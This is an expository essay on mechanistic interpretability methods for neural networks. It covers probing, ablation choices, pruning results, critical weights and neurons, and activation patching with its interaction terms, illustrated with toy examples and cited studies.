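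Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. They regard many of the probe's features as readouts that don't drive behaviour. But removing the features that ranked high only on the probe's list still had several times the effect of removing random ones, so alignment with the probe is weak evidence of influence.

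Information that probes can decode affects predictions more in some models than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover relations between a concept and its parent category in all four models tested. In two Llama models, the directions that the probes found also had a fairly strong effect on word predictions, while in Qwen3 14B the effect was often weak.

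A model can even carry the right answer and still give the wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes this for questions about which of two things causes the other. Its controls are stricter than usual. The probe's answer must reverse when the experimenter reverses the causal direction in an otherwise matching question, and both a sham probe and a probe along a random direction must do no better than chance. These controls make it much less likely that the probe is only detecting the wording of the question, but they can't show what the model does with the information.

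### Activity and apparent output as evidence

A component's level of activity is even weaker evidence than a probe result. In the toy model, d is active on every run but has no effect on the output. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a feature's average activity had almost no correlation with the answer's sensitivity to it (r = 0.07). A small signal can also have a large effect if later components amplify it.

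Activity can also look meaningful without being important. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-70B by how well their activity matched human brain activity. Removing heads in this order did less damage than removing them in order of their measured effect on the answer. Removing the 125 heads with the largest measured effect, about 2.4% of the total, lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 71.5% to below the 25% expected by chance.

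In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) reports a similar result for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. Then he measured how well the model predicted which genes would change when experimenters suppressed another gene, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the top 50 heads lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads instead lowered it to 0.697.

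That comparison may be unfair. The baseline of 0.704 is the same as the score for attention in layer 13, and the match with known links was strongest in the late layers. If Kendiukhov measured the score at layer 13, removing heads from later layers could not have changed it. Removing every head in layer 14 left it at exactly the baseline, which fits this explanation.

Another approach, direct logit attribution, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the component promotes. This treats the output as if nothing later would alter it, so it misses effects that pass through later components and can count effects that later components cancel.

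Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such cancellation in a four-layer language model. Six heads in the third layer erased about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicted "bottom", and according to direct logit attribution, the first-layer head favoured this over "top". But when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. The contributions of four other heads changed sharply under the same test. The method therefore needs checking, although one head in a small model can't show how common the problem is.

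These signs are more useful in combination. Tiwari and colleagues changed answers on 17.6% of statements when they chose features by both activity and alignment with the probe, compared with 6.1% when they used alignment alone. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) scores attention heads by both the size and direction of their contributions. Removing the six heads with the highest combined scores did at least as much damage as removing those chosen by either measure alone. Combined scores are a sensible way to decide what to remove first.

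### Harding's three conditions

Harding sets a stricter standard for saying that a component represents a property. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, she requires that the component's activity carry information about the property and that the model use that information. She also requires that the activity be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

A successful probe establishes that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the experimenter reduces the information without changing anything else and checks whether performance worsens in the expected way. Suppose a model must continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. If it uses the subject's number, erasing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A switch to "was", which is also singular, would not be evidence that the model used number. In practice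 nobody can hold every other property constant, so Harding treats the test as an ideal that experiments approximate.

For the third condition, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the experimenter would edit the activity so that it indicates that "waltzes" is a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence. A component that carried no information about parts of speech could not misrepresent them, so this edit would not correct an error in it.

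Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts versions of Harding's first two conditions but rejects the third, which Harding includes on the grounds that misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that a traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will consistently fail, and that a map with only the highways right is good enough for a driver who never leaves them. Behaviour can therefore fail when the representation is accurate and succeed when it is partly wrong. That seems right, but Harding's test is still useful for finding out whether a particular error came from a particular component.

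Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, since a city map should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. The narrower, task-specific claim is the relevant one for deciding which components a given prediction depends on. Yetman agrees that carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A map carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate.

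Observation alone can establish only the first of Harding's conditions. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a partial exception for the third. If we assume that only linearly decodable information is usable, the mistakes of the best linear decoder may count as misrepresentations. But these are the decoder's mistakes, and we need an intervention to find out whether the model makes the same ones.

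Observation can sometimes prove that a component is unused. In the toy model, nothing connects d to the score, so there is no need to test this by removing d. Similarly, Huang and Chang's model reads its answer from the CLS token, so information in the other tokens after the last layer cannot affect the count.

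## Removing a component and measuring the loss

Most components connect to the output, so researchers need an experiment to find out whether a prediction depends on them. The most direct experiment is ablation, the removal test used in the toy model. It is quick to run, but the result is easy to misread, whether the loss is large or absent.

### One experiment from start to finish

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, worked through a complete example on GPT-2 small. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, so the right continuation was the fourth. The experiment had five steps:

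1. Choose the unit. Huang tested each of the 144 attention heads.
2. Choose what replaces its output. Here it was zero.
3. Run the model on the prompts again, with one head removed at a time.
4. Measure the loss, in this case the fall in the log-probability of the right word.
5. Compare the result with the effect of removing random parts of the same size and type.

Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and then measured their effects on 100 new ones, since heads can look important by luck on the prompts used to pick them. On the new prompts, removing one of the five lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, whose average effect was 0.051.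 None of the 2,000 sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five.

As with IOI, accuracy could miss partial damage on the copying prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 99.5% right. On a second task, simple addition, the model got nothing right, so removing a component could not lower its accuracy. Log-probability could still fall on both tasks.

The results also depended on where in the code the removal took place. An attention block computes each head's output separately, then mixes the outputs with a single matrix. An earlier program that Huang audited set part of the block's output to zero after this mixing, so it removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The effects it measured had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

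### Lesions, and why retraining is a different experiment

The idea comes from the study of the brain, where researchers inferred what a region does from what patients or animals could no longer do after losing it. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. As Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, he argued that even the designers of a complex system often don't know what each part contributes, but can find out by removing parts. The method works only on a system that still does something when damaged. Neural networks mostly meet this condition, and unlike with a brain, an experimenter can undo the damage and try again on exactly the same model.

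Machine-learning researchers also use "ablation" for a different experiment, in which they leave a part out before training, train the smaller model and report how much worse it is. The two kinds of ablation can give very different results, as they did for DETR, a transformer that finds and labels objects in images. Its designers found that a version trained without any encoder layers, which process the image first, scored only 3.9 points lower on a standard measure of detection. Hütten and colleagues set half of the weights that produce the encoder's queries, keys and values to zero in the trained DETR, repeating this with 100 random choices of weights. A measure of how well the predicted boxes fitted the objects fell by 39 points from 70, and a score for naming the objects fell by 29 from 85. The two experiments used different measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but removing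 half of these weights after training seems to have done much more harm than training without an encoder.

A model trained without an encoder learns to make predictions without one, whereas the later layers of the finished DETR had learned to rely on its encoder. Retraining without a part therefore shows whether the task needs such a part, while removing it from a trained model shows whether that model uses it. In the toy model, retraining without *a* could simply produce a larger *b*, but that wouldn't mean *a* had no effect in the original.

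The same caution applies when researchers train a model further after removing something. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports little loss with 30–50% of a model's layers removed, but the models were then trained further, so the remaining layers may have learned to do some of what the removed layers did.

Removing part of a model can also have effects that its design would not suggest. Hütten and colleagues expected the decoder, which turns the processed image into predictions, to be the most sensitive part of DETR. But zeroing half the weights in one of the decoder's two kinds of attention barely affected the boxes DETR drew around objects and slightly improved its naming of them. They suggest that the rest of the decoder gets what it needs by another route. Two successors to DETR were less affected by removal than the original.

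### A network has no natural "off" value

In a trained network, zero is just another value, so setting a component's output to zero is a less natural way to remove it than it seemed in the toy model. If the output always lies near 10, later components have never received a 0 from it and may respond strangely to one.

Suppose a component's output A is 8, 10 or 12, equally often, and a later component computes

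y = max(0, A − 9) + 5 × max(0, 6 − A)

A never falls below 6 on normal inputs, so the second term is always 0 and y is 0, 1 or 3. If an experimenter sets A to zero, the second term rises to 30. The change in y is large, but most of it comes from a term that does not affect the model's normal behaviour.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares setting a component's output to zero with three other choices of value. Write A(x) for the component's output on input x, M(x) for the model's normal output, and M(x, a) for the model's output when the experimenter sets the component's output to a. X and X′ are inputs drawn independently from the task, and E is an average over such draws. The loss L measures how far apart two outputs are, and the damage from an ablation is the average of L between the altered output and M(X). The table applies each method to the example,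 with the squared difference in y as the loss.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Value in the example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 823 |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)] | 10 | 1.67 |
| Resample ablation | A(X′) | 8, 10 or 12 at random | 3.11 |
| Optimal ablation | the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | about 10.3 | 1.56 |

None of these replacements contains any information about the current input. Optimal ablation always gives the lowest loss of any such method. A replacement that ignores the input is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected loss of a random choice is an average of the losses from those constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

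Li and Janson use this result to separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model into a state that never occurred in training. Any loss above the optimal figure must come from spoofing, since the optimal constant deletes just as much information. In the example, spoofing accounts for all but 1.56 of the 823.

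Spoofing seems to be a large problem in practice. Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. A ranking of components by zero ablation may therefore reflect how badly the model handles zeros more than which components it needs.

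In image classifiers, however, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that setting units to their mean did significantly more harm than setting them to zero. This is probably because these units output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers routinely receive zeros.

Mean and optimal ablation can also miss a contribution that zero ablation detects. In the toy model, a is always 1, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing, even though it supplies a third of the score. Mean, resample and optimal ablation measure whether the variation in a component's output matters. Zero ablation also measures whether the model depends on the constant part. Someone who wants to know what information a component carries should prefer the first three, while someone planning to delete it also needs zero ablation.

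### Single units and attention heads

Morcos and colleagues removed units from three image classifiers to see whether the easily interpreted ones mattered most. They scored each unit's selectivity, or how much more active it was for one class of image than for the others. Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing a unit caused. The correlation between the two was only 0.095 in a network that classified handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in one that classified small photographs, so the more selective units there tended to matter less. They also trained some networks on randomly labelled images, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster as units were removed, which suggests that memorising uses more of a network's parts.

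Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With so many classes, a 23-point fall in one lowers the average by less than a tenth of a point. When they removed the ten most important units for a class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

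In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested attention heads in a model that translated English into French. They removed the 96 self-attention heads of its encoder one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. They then removed heads from the whole model together, starting with those that seemed least important. Quality held up until about 20% of the heads were gone, then dropped sharply. In BERT the limit was about 40%. The translation model could therefore do without almost any single encoder head, but it could not do without most of its heads at once, so the first test does not show that the other 88 heads were useless.

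### Pruning whole layers and experts

Engineers also prune models, removing parts to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Whether the removed parts appear unnecessary depends heavily on the test used. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that the deeper layers of language models seemed inessential for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but that removing any layers lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

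The contrast is sharper in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned layers from Qwen3-8B, starting with those that changed the residual stream least. MMLU scores declined gradually, but performance on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, collapsed once two or three layers were removed. Letting the model reason at greater length then no longer helped much. Results for removing one layer were mixed, with accuracy collapsing in one evaluation and largely holding up in another. Many of the failures were loops. Before pruning, one answer in ten repeated the same long passage at least ten times, and with two layers removed, every answer did. Further training on 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the loops but did not restore the original performance.

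They also removed each layer of another model, s1.1-7B, on its own, and found that almost every layer mattered for AIME24. Evidently, a layer that isn't needed to recall a fact can still matter for an argument thousands of words long, where errors have more chances to build up.

The measured loss also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, pruned two recent models in which each MLP block consists of many experts, only a few of which process any given token. They gave each model up to 2,048 attempts at every mathematics problem and 512 at every programming problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the number of problems solved as a share of the number the full model solved, averaged over four problem sets.

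| Half removed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| MLP neurons | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Layers | 9.4% | 5.4% |

With half of their experts removed, the models could still solve as many problems as before, but less reliably. On a single attempt, Qwen kept 92.8% of its accuracy and GLM kept 75.8%. The removed experts therefore count as idle if a model only has to be able to solve a problem, but not if it has to solve it usually.

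Allowing 2,048 attempts makes the test lenient, because answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and that many random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time. But guessing can't explain the result for Qwen. With half of its experts, it needed 22 attempts to reach 90% of the full model's total on the 2026 AIME problems, while the full model needed 20. With 80% of its experts removed, it needed 1,319.

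The comparison between rows is also slightly biased against neurons and layers. Removing experts leaves computation per token almost unchanged, because the model still uses the same number of experts for each token, while removing neurons or layers reduces it. Song and Zheng also removed the experts that a selection method rated least important, so their result shows only that this particular half can be removed.

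### A few weights that break everything

Removing a single number can damage a model more than removing whole layers. Earlier researchers had identified "super weights", individual entries in a model's matrices whose removal ruins its output. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested the idea on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. In five models they zeroed the weights that the earlier work had listed, between one and six per model, and performance collapsed in all five. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better) from 13 to 47,951. Zeroing one in Mistral-7B lowered its score on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give.

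In the other five models, zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this doesn't follow, because they chose these weights by size alone. The earlier researchers had found super weights by looking for spikes in activity. One of the unaffected models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which collapsed when it lost three weights from the original list. The results show that size is a poor guide to importance, but they don't establish whether these five models have super weights elsewhere.

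Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to an input, ranked neurons by how much their activity changed, and zeroed them in that order until the model failed. Every model had a critical set of between 3 and 45 neurons. Zeroing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000 and lowered its scores on seven benchmarks to zero. Zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons in models of similar size did far less damage.

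### Reading a large loss

The models depend on these neurons for almost any prediction, so the neurons are poor explanations of any particular one. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. With two of its three critical neurons removed, the model still gave "Paris" a probability of 46%. With all three removed, the probability was 0.0005%. This doesn't show that the three neurons store the location of Paris, because removing them destroys the model's other predictions too.

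A comparison with random parts doesn't exclude this kind of general damage, because removing critical neurons does much more harm than removing random ones. It shows only that the chosen parts matter more than arbitrary parts, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of random sets. If b of R random sets do at least as much harm as the chosen set, the usual p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.5 with one random set, 0.048 with 20 and 0.004 with 250.

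Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, point out that two recent studies of vision-language models relied on a single random set. They show that this can be misleading, using a related test that forces heads to attend to a chosen region of an image instead of removing them. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so the same finding could look strong or worthless depending on which set was drawn.

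Kadir and Sonntag's removal test in Qwen3-VL-8B controls for general damage. They stopped sets of 100 heads from attending to an image, measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, and subtracted the fall when the image was unrelated to the question. They chose the heads in twelve ways, and two of the resulting sets scored clearly higher than all 250 random sets with the same number of heads per layer. One of the two scored 0.126, while the random sets averaged about zero. They then tried sets chosen to do as much general harm as possible, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads, and none scored above 0.025. These results make it much more likely that the two sets carry visual information that the model uses.

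Results for a second task can also provide a useful comparison. Removing the five heads Huang studied in GPT-2 small hurt performance much more than removing the random sets of heads, but Huang could not establish that the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic.

Trying several replacement values may also show what kind of contribution a part makes. Earlier work summarised by Subramanian and colleagues found extreme spikes of activity that stay at fixed positions and are constant whatever the input. If the critical neurons carry such spikes, replacing each neuron's activity with its average at the same position should do much less harm than replacing it with zero. That would suggest that the model relies on these neurons as constants rather than for any information they carry about the input.

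### Reading a missing loss

The critical neurons also illustrate the opposite problem, that removing components one at a time can make each one seem almost unimportant when the group is essential. Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four they had found in Llama-3.2-1B, whose normal perplexity was 17.9. Removing any one of them raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

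Parts b and c of the toy model behave the same way, and in both cases the solution is to remove the components together. A large model has too many combinations to test them all, so researchers use a ranking to choose which components to remove together. Qin and colleagues compared several rankings, and those based on the size of a neuron's activity or gradient failed to identify the critical sets even after 1,000 removals. A failed search for a harmful combination is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The loss can also stay small because later components compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair.

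Removing more components at once does more general damage, which can make the result hard to interpret. When the translation model failed after losing more than 20% of its heads, it may have lost the last of several interchangeable heads, or too little of the model may have been left. Removing random sets of the same size from the same layers can help distinguish these explanations. If certain heads are backups for one another, removing them together should do more harm than removing one of these random sets.

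## Replacing a component's activity with its activity on another input

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, so it can't show which part of the contribution a prediction depends on. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher picks a second input that differs from the first in one respect, and replaces the component's activity on the first input with its activity on the second. The part of the contribution that reflects what the two inputs share stays roughly the same.

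### One pair of prompts, two experiments

Take the standard IOI prompt and a twin that differs by one word:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (right answer "Mary")
- Altered: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (right answer "John")

The score for both is the logit difference in favour of "Mary", so it should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the altered one. To test an attention head, a researcher would:

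1. Run the model on both prompts and store the head's output on each.
2. Run it again on one prompt, overwriting the head's output with the one stored from the other prompt.
3. Let all later components recompute, and record how far the score moves.

The replacement can be made in either direction. Noising puts activity from the altered run into the clean run to see whether this spoils the answer. Denoising puts activity from the clean run into the altered run to see whether this restores the answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) treat noising as a test of whether the activity is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it, but they warn that the two are not symmetric.

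In one example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Noising either component, by replacing its activity with its activity on random words, spoils the answer. Denoising runs the model on random words and restores a component's activity from the original prompt. Denoising the head alone does not recover the answer, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron alone does, because its restored activity already reflects the head's output. A component can therefore pass the denoising test merely by being the last step. To trace the earlier steps, researchers use path patching, in which the replacement reaches only one chosen later component.

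Denoising can also give a false positive. Suppose the score is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the altered one. A patch that only disrupts the altered run, so that the model no longer prefers either name, raises the score to 0, which looks like restoring half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two names separately.

### Natural and pure indirect effects

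Write x for the clean prompt, x′ for the altered one and M for the component. Y(x) is the model's score on x, and Y(x, M(x′)) is its score on x when M has the activity it had on x′. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is how much of the score disappears. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is how much comes back:

NIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

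Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between them the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′)

It measures how much the component's effect depends on the prompt the rest of the model is processing. In the toy model, where the score is a + max(b, c), suppose that a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2 on the clean input, and that all three are 0 on the altered one.

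| Part | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| b | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | −2 |
| c | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | −2 |

The interaction is negative when components are redundant and positive when a component, like the head that copies "Nobel", works only if others are working too.

Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three different names in each altered prompt. One head in the tenth layer is among the few called "name movers" because they copy the right name to the end of the prompt. It had the highest PIE of any head (2.575) but ranked only 12th by NIE (0.294). Four backup heads with a similar role ranked 4th to 12th by PIE and 15th to 128th by NIE.

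Ranking by PIE misses most of a different group, the nine heads that help to detect the repeated name and pass on where it occurred. All nine were in the top 26 by NIE, but only one was by PIE, because the altered prompts contain no repeated name to detect. Patching in only one direction would therefore miss one group or the other.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and the curvature of the function that turns the two into a score. If that function is linear, the interaction is zero. Some benchmarks use transformers that a compiler produces from known programs. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was zero for every component and pair of inputs, so a method that ignores interactions could do well on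 these benchmarks but badly on GPT-2.

### The altered prompt sets the question

In the clean prompt, the right name, "Mary", comes first. This table, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda's, shows which facts about that prompt each altered prompt changes.

| Names in the altered prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | The position of the right name, but not its identity |
| John and Mary … Mary | The identity of the right name, but not its position |
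| Mary and John … Mary | Both |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and no name now occurs twice |

Patching can find only components whose activity differs between the two prompts. A component that registers only that some name has occurred twice does the same thing on the clean prompt and on the first three altered ones, so patching it has no effect, even if the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them reveals components that process who the leader is, but not the ones that make the answer a country.

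The choice of altered prompt changes the results considerably. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used altered prompts that only exchanged the names, NIE and PIE ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With three different names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium to 0.15. One head that helps detect repetition ranked second by NIE with three different names, but fell outside the top 26 when the names were only exchanged. Its rank therefore depends as much on which kinds of prompt are compared as on the model.

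Some researchers add random noise to the clean prompt's embeddings instead of writing a matching second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that this method is very sensitive to the noise level, because with slightly less noise than the original study used, the model may still be able to answer correctly.

### Whether an effect carries over

Researchers often explain a circuit by combining effects they measured one head at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that this assumes each effect would stay the same if other heads changed. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A makes B recompute, and patching B leaves A at its clean value, so neither experiment shows what changing B would do once A has changed.

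They calculate how much single patches leave undetermined in an idealised case, where the connections are linear and the score is a polynomial of degree three or less in the components' outputs. With two components, ten coefficients describe the possible mechanisms, and single patches can determine only seven combinations of them. With five components, there are 56 coefficients, and single patches determine 16 combinations.

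A researcher can test whether B's effect depends on A by changing A, running the model once with B held at its clean output and once with B at a replacement value, and comparing the difference with B's effect when A is unchanged. Kadu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, where A was a head that signals which name to avoid and B was a name mover that receives the signal. The name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was unresolved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large interactions when the rest of the model switched to another prompt. The two findings are compatible because Kadu and colleagues changed only one upstream head.

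### Estimating the effect with gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. That is manageable for GPT-2 small's heads, but not for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a larger model. Gradient methods estimate all the effects at once. The gradient ∂Y/∂M gives the rate at which the score changes as the component's output changes, so for a small change

NIE ≈ (M(x) − M(x′)) · ∂Y/∂M

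Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to connections. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient of the score with respect to the receiving component's input. Doing this for every connection on a pair of prompts takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together.

The estimate is exact only if the score changes at a constant rate. Suppose a component's output A is 8 on one prompt and 12 on the other, and a later component computes max(0, A − 9). Replacing 8 with 12 changes the result by 3. The gradient is 0 at 8 and 1 at 12, so multiplying it by the difference of 4 gives an estimate of 0 or 4, depending on which prompt's gradient is used.

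The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two extremes. At 8.5, 9.5, 10.5 and 11.5 the gradients are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 0.75, by 4 gives the correct answer of 3. In practice, as Li and Subramani describe it, the points lie on a straight line between the two inputs, not between two values of one component, so the result is still approximate. Each extra point requires more computation, though far less than a separate run for every component would.

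Gradients don't show how other components would respond to a large change. If b = 2 and c = 1.9 in the toy model, the gradient is 1 for b and 0 for c. The estimated effect of reducing b to zero is therefore 2, but the true effect is 0.1 because c takes over. The zero estimate for c also makes it look idle. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object in *Slaying the Hydra* that first-order estimates discard interactions. Different gradient methods can also select different components, so it is worth confirming the highest-scoring ones by exact patching.

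### Contrast and level

Patching and ablation can disagree about the same component even when nothing compensates for the change. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why with a model in which several carriers, such as heads or MLP blocks, each add something to a score. The sign of the score determines the decision. If cᵢ(A) and cᵢ(B) are what carrier i adds on inputs A and B, then on input B:

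- patching in the carrier's activity from A changes the score by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B)
- ablating the carrier changes the score by −cᵢ(B)

Patching therefore measures the carrier's contrast between two inputs, and ablation measures its level on one. Neither quantity limits the other.

Suppose there are two carriers, each contributing 3 on input A and 0 on input B, with a constant offset of −2.

| Experiment | Score on A | Score on B |
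|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Patch one carrier from A into B | – | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 |
| Patch one carrier from B into A | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 | – |
| Ablate one carrier | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 |
| Ablate both carriers | −2 | −2 |

Patching either carrier from A into B flips the decision, but ablating either one alone flips the decision on neither input. Each carrier therefore looks decisive in the first test and dispensable in the second. Both results are correct because one carrier is enough to make the score positive. The decision on A flips only if both are ablated.

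Here patching from B into A gives the same result as ablation only because the carriers are at zero on B. If we add a third carrier that contributes 5 on both inputs and lower the offset to −7, the scores stay at 4 and −2. Patching the third carrier has no effect in either direction, because its contribution is the same on both inputs. But ablating it lowers the score on A from 4 to −1, which flips the decision.

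The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Each carrier adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the input.
- Changing one carrier leaves all the others, and the rest of the computation, as they were.
- The decision depends on the sign of a linear function of the total.

Given these assumptions, the proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. The second assumption is the doubtful one, because ablating a head changes the input to the MLP block in its own layer and to all later components. Khemais derives the resulting error only for a head and the MLP block that follows it in the same layer.

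His experiments used small four-layer transformers trained on an artificial task. Each prompt listed keys and their values, followed by a marker showing whether the last token was a key or a coded version of one. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block flipped the answer on 85% of pairs, yet ablating the weights that feed the same site left 57% of answers correct. This fits the theorem, although the network still needs the component for many prompts, since removing it spoils 43% of answers.

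The networks in these tests had no final normalisation step, so the third assumption held by design, unlike in GPT-2. Across 39 combinations of ablated carriers in five networks, the simplified model got worse at predicting the ablated network's answers as the interaction between carriers grew (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that had separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 combinations failed when Khemais tried it on all 39. He repeated the main checks on a second task, but with only one network, and none of the networks processed natural language. The experiments show that the disagreement can occur in a trained transformer, but not how often it occurs in large language models.

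### Patching a direction that the model does not use

A researcher can also patch a single direction within a component's activity and leave the rest alone. This makes it possible to look for one piece of information, such as the position of a name, but it introduces a new kind of error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x to its output y:

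h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second affects the output but is dormant, meaning it never varies.

We can also patch along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads the difference equally over both units. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 5, although the patch left h₃ unchanged and acted through h₂, which is always zero in normal runs.

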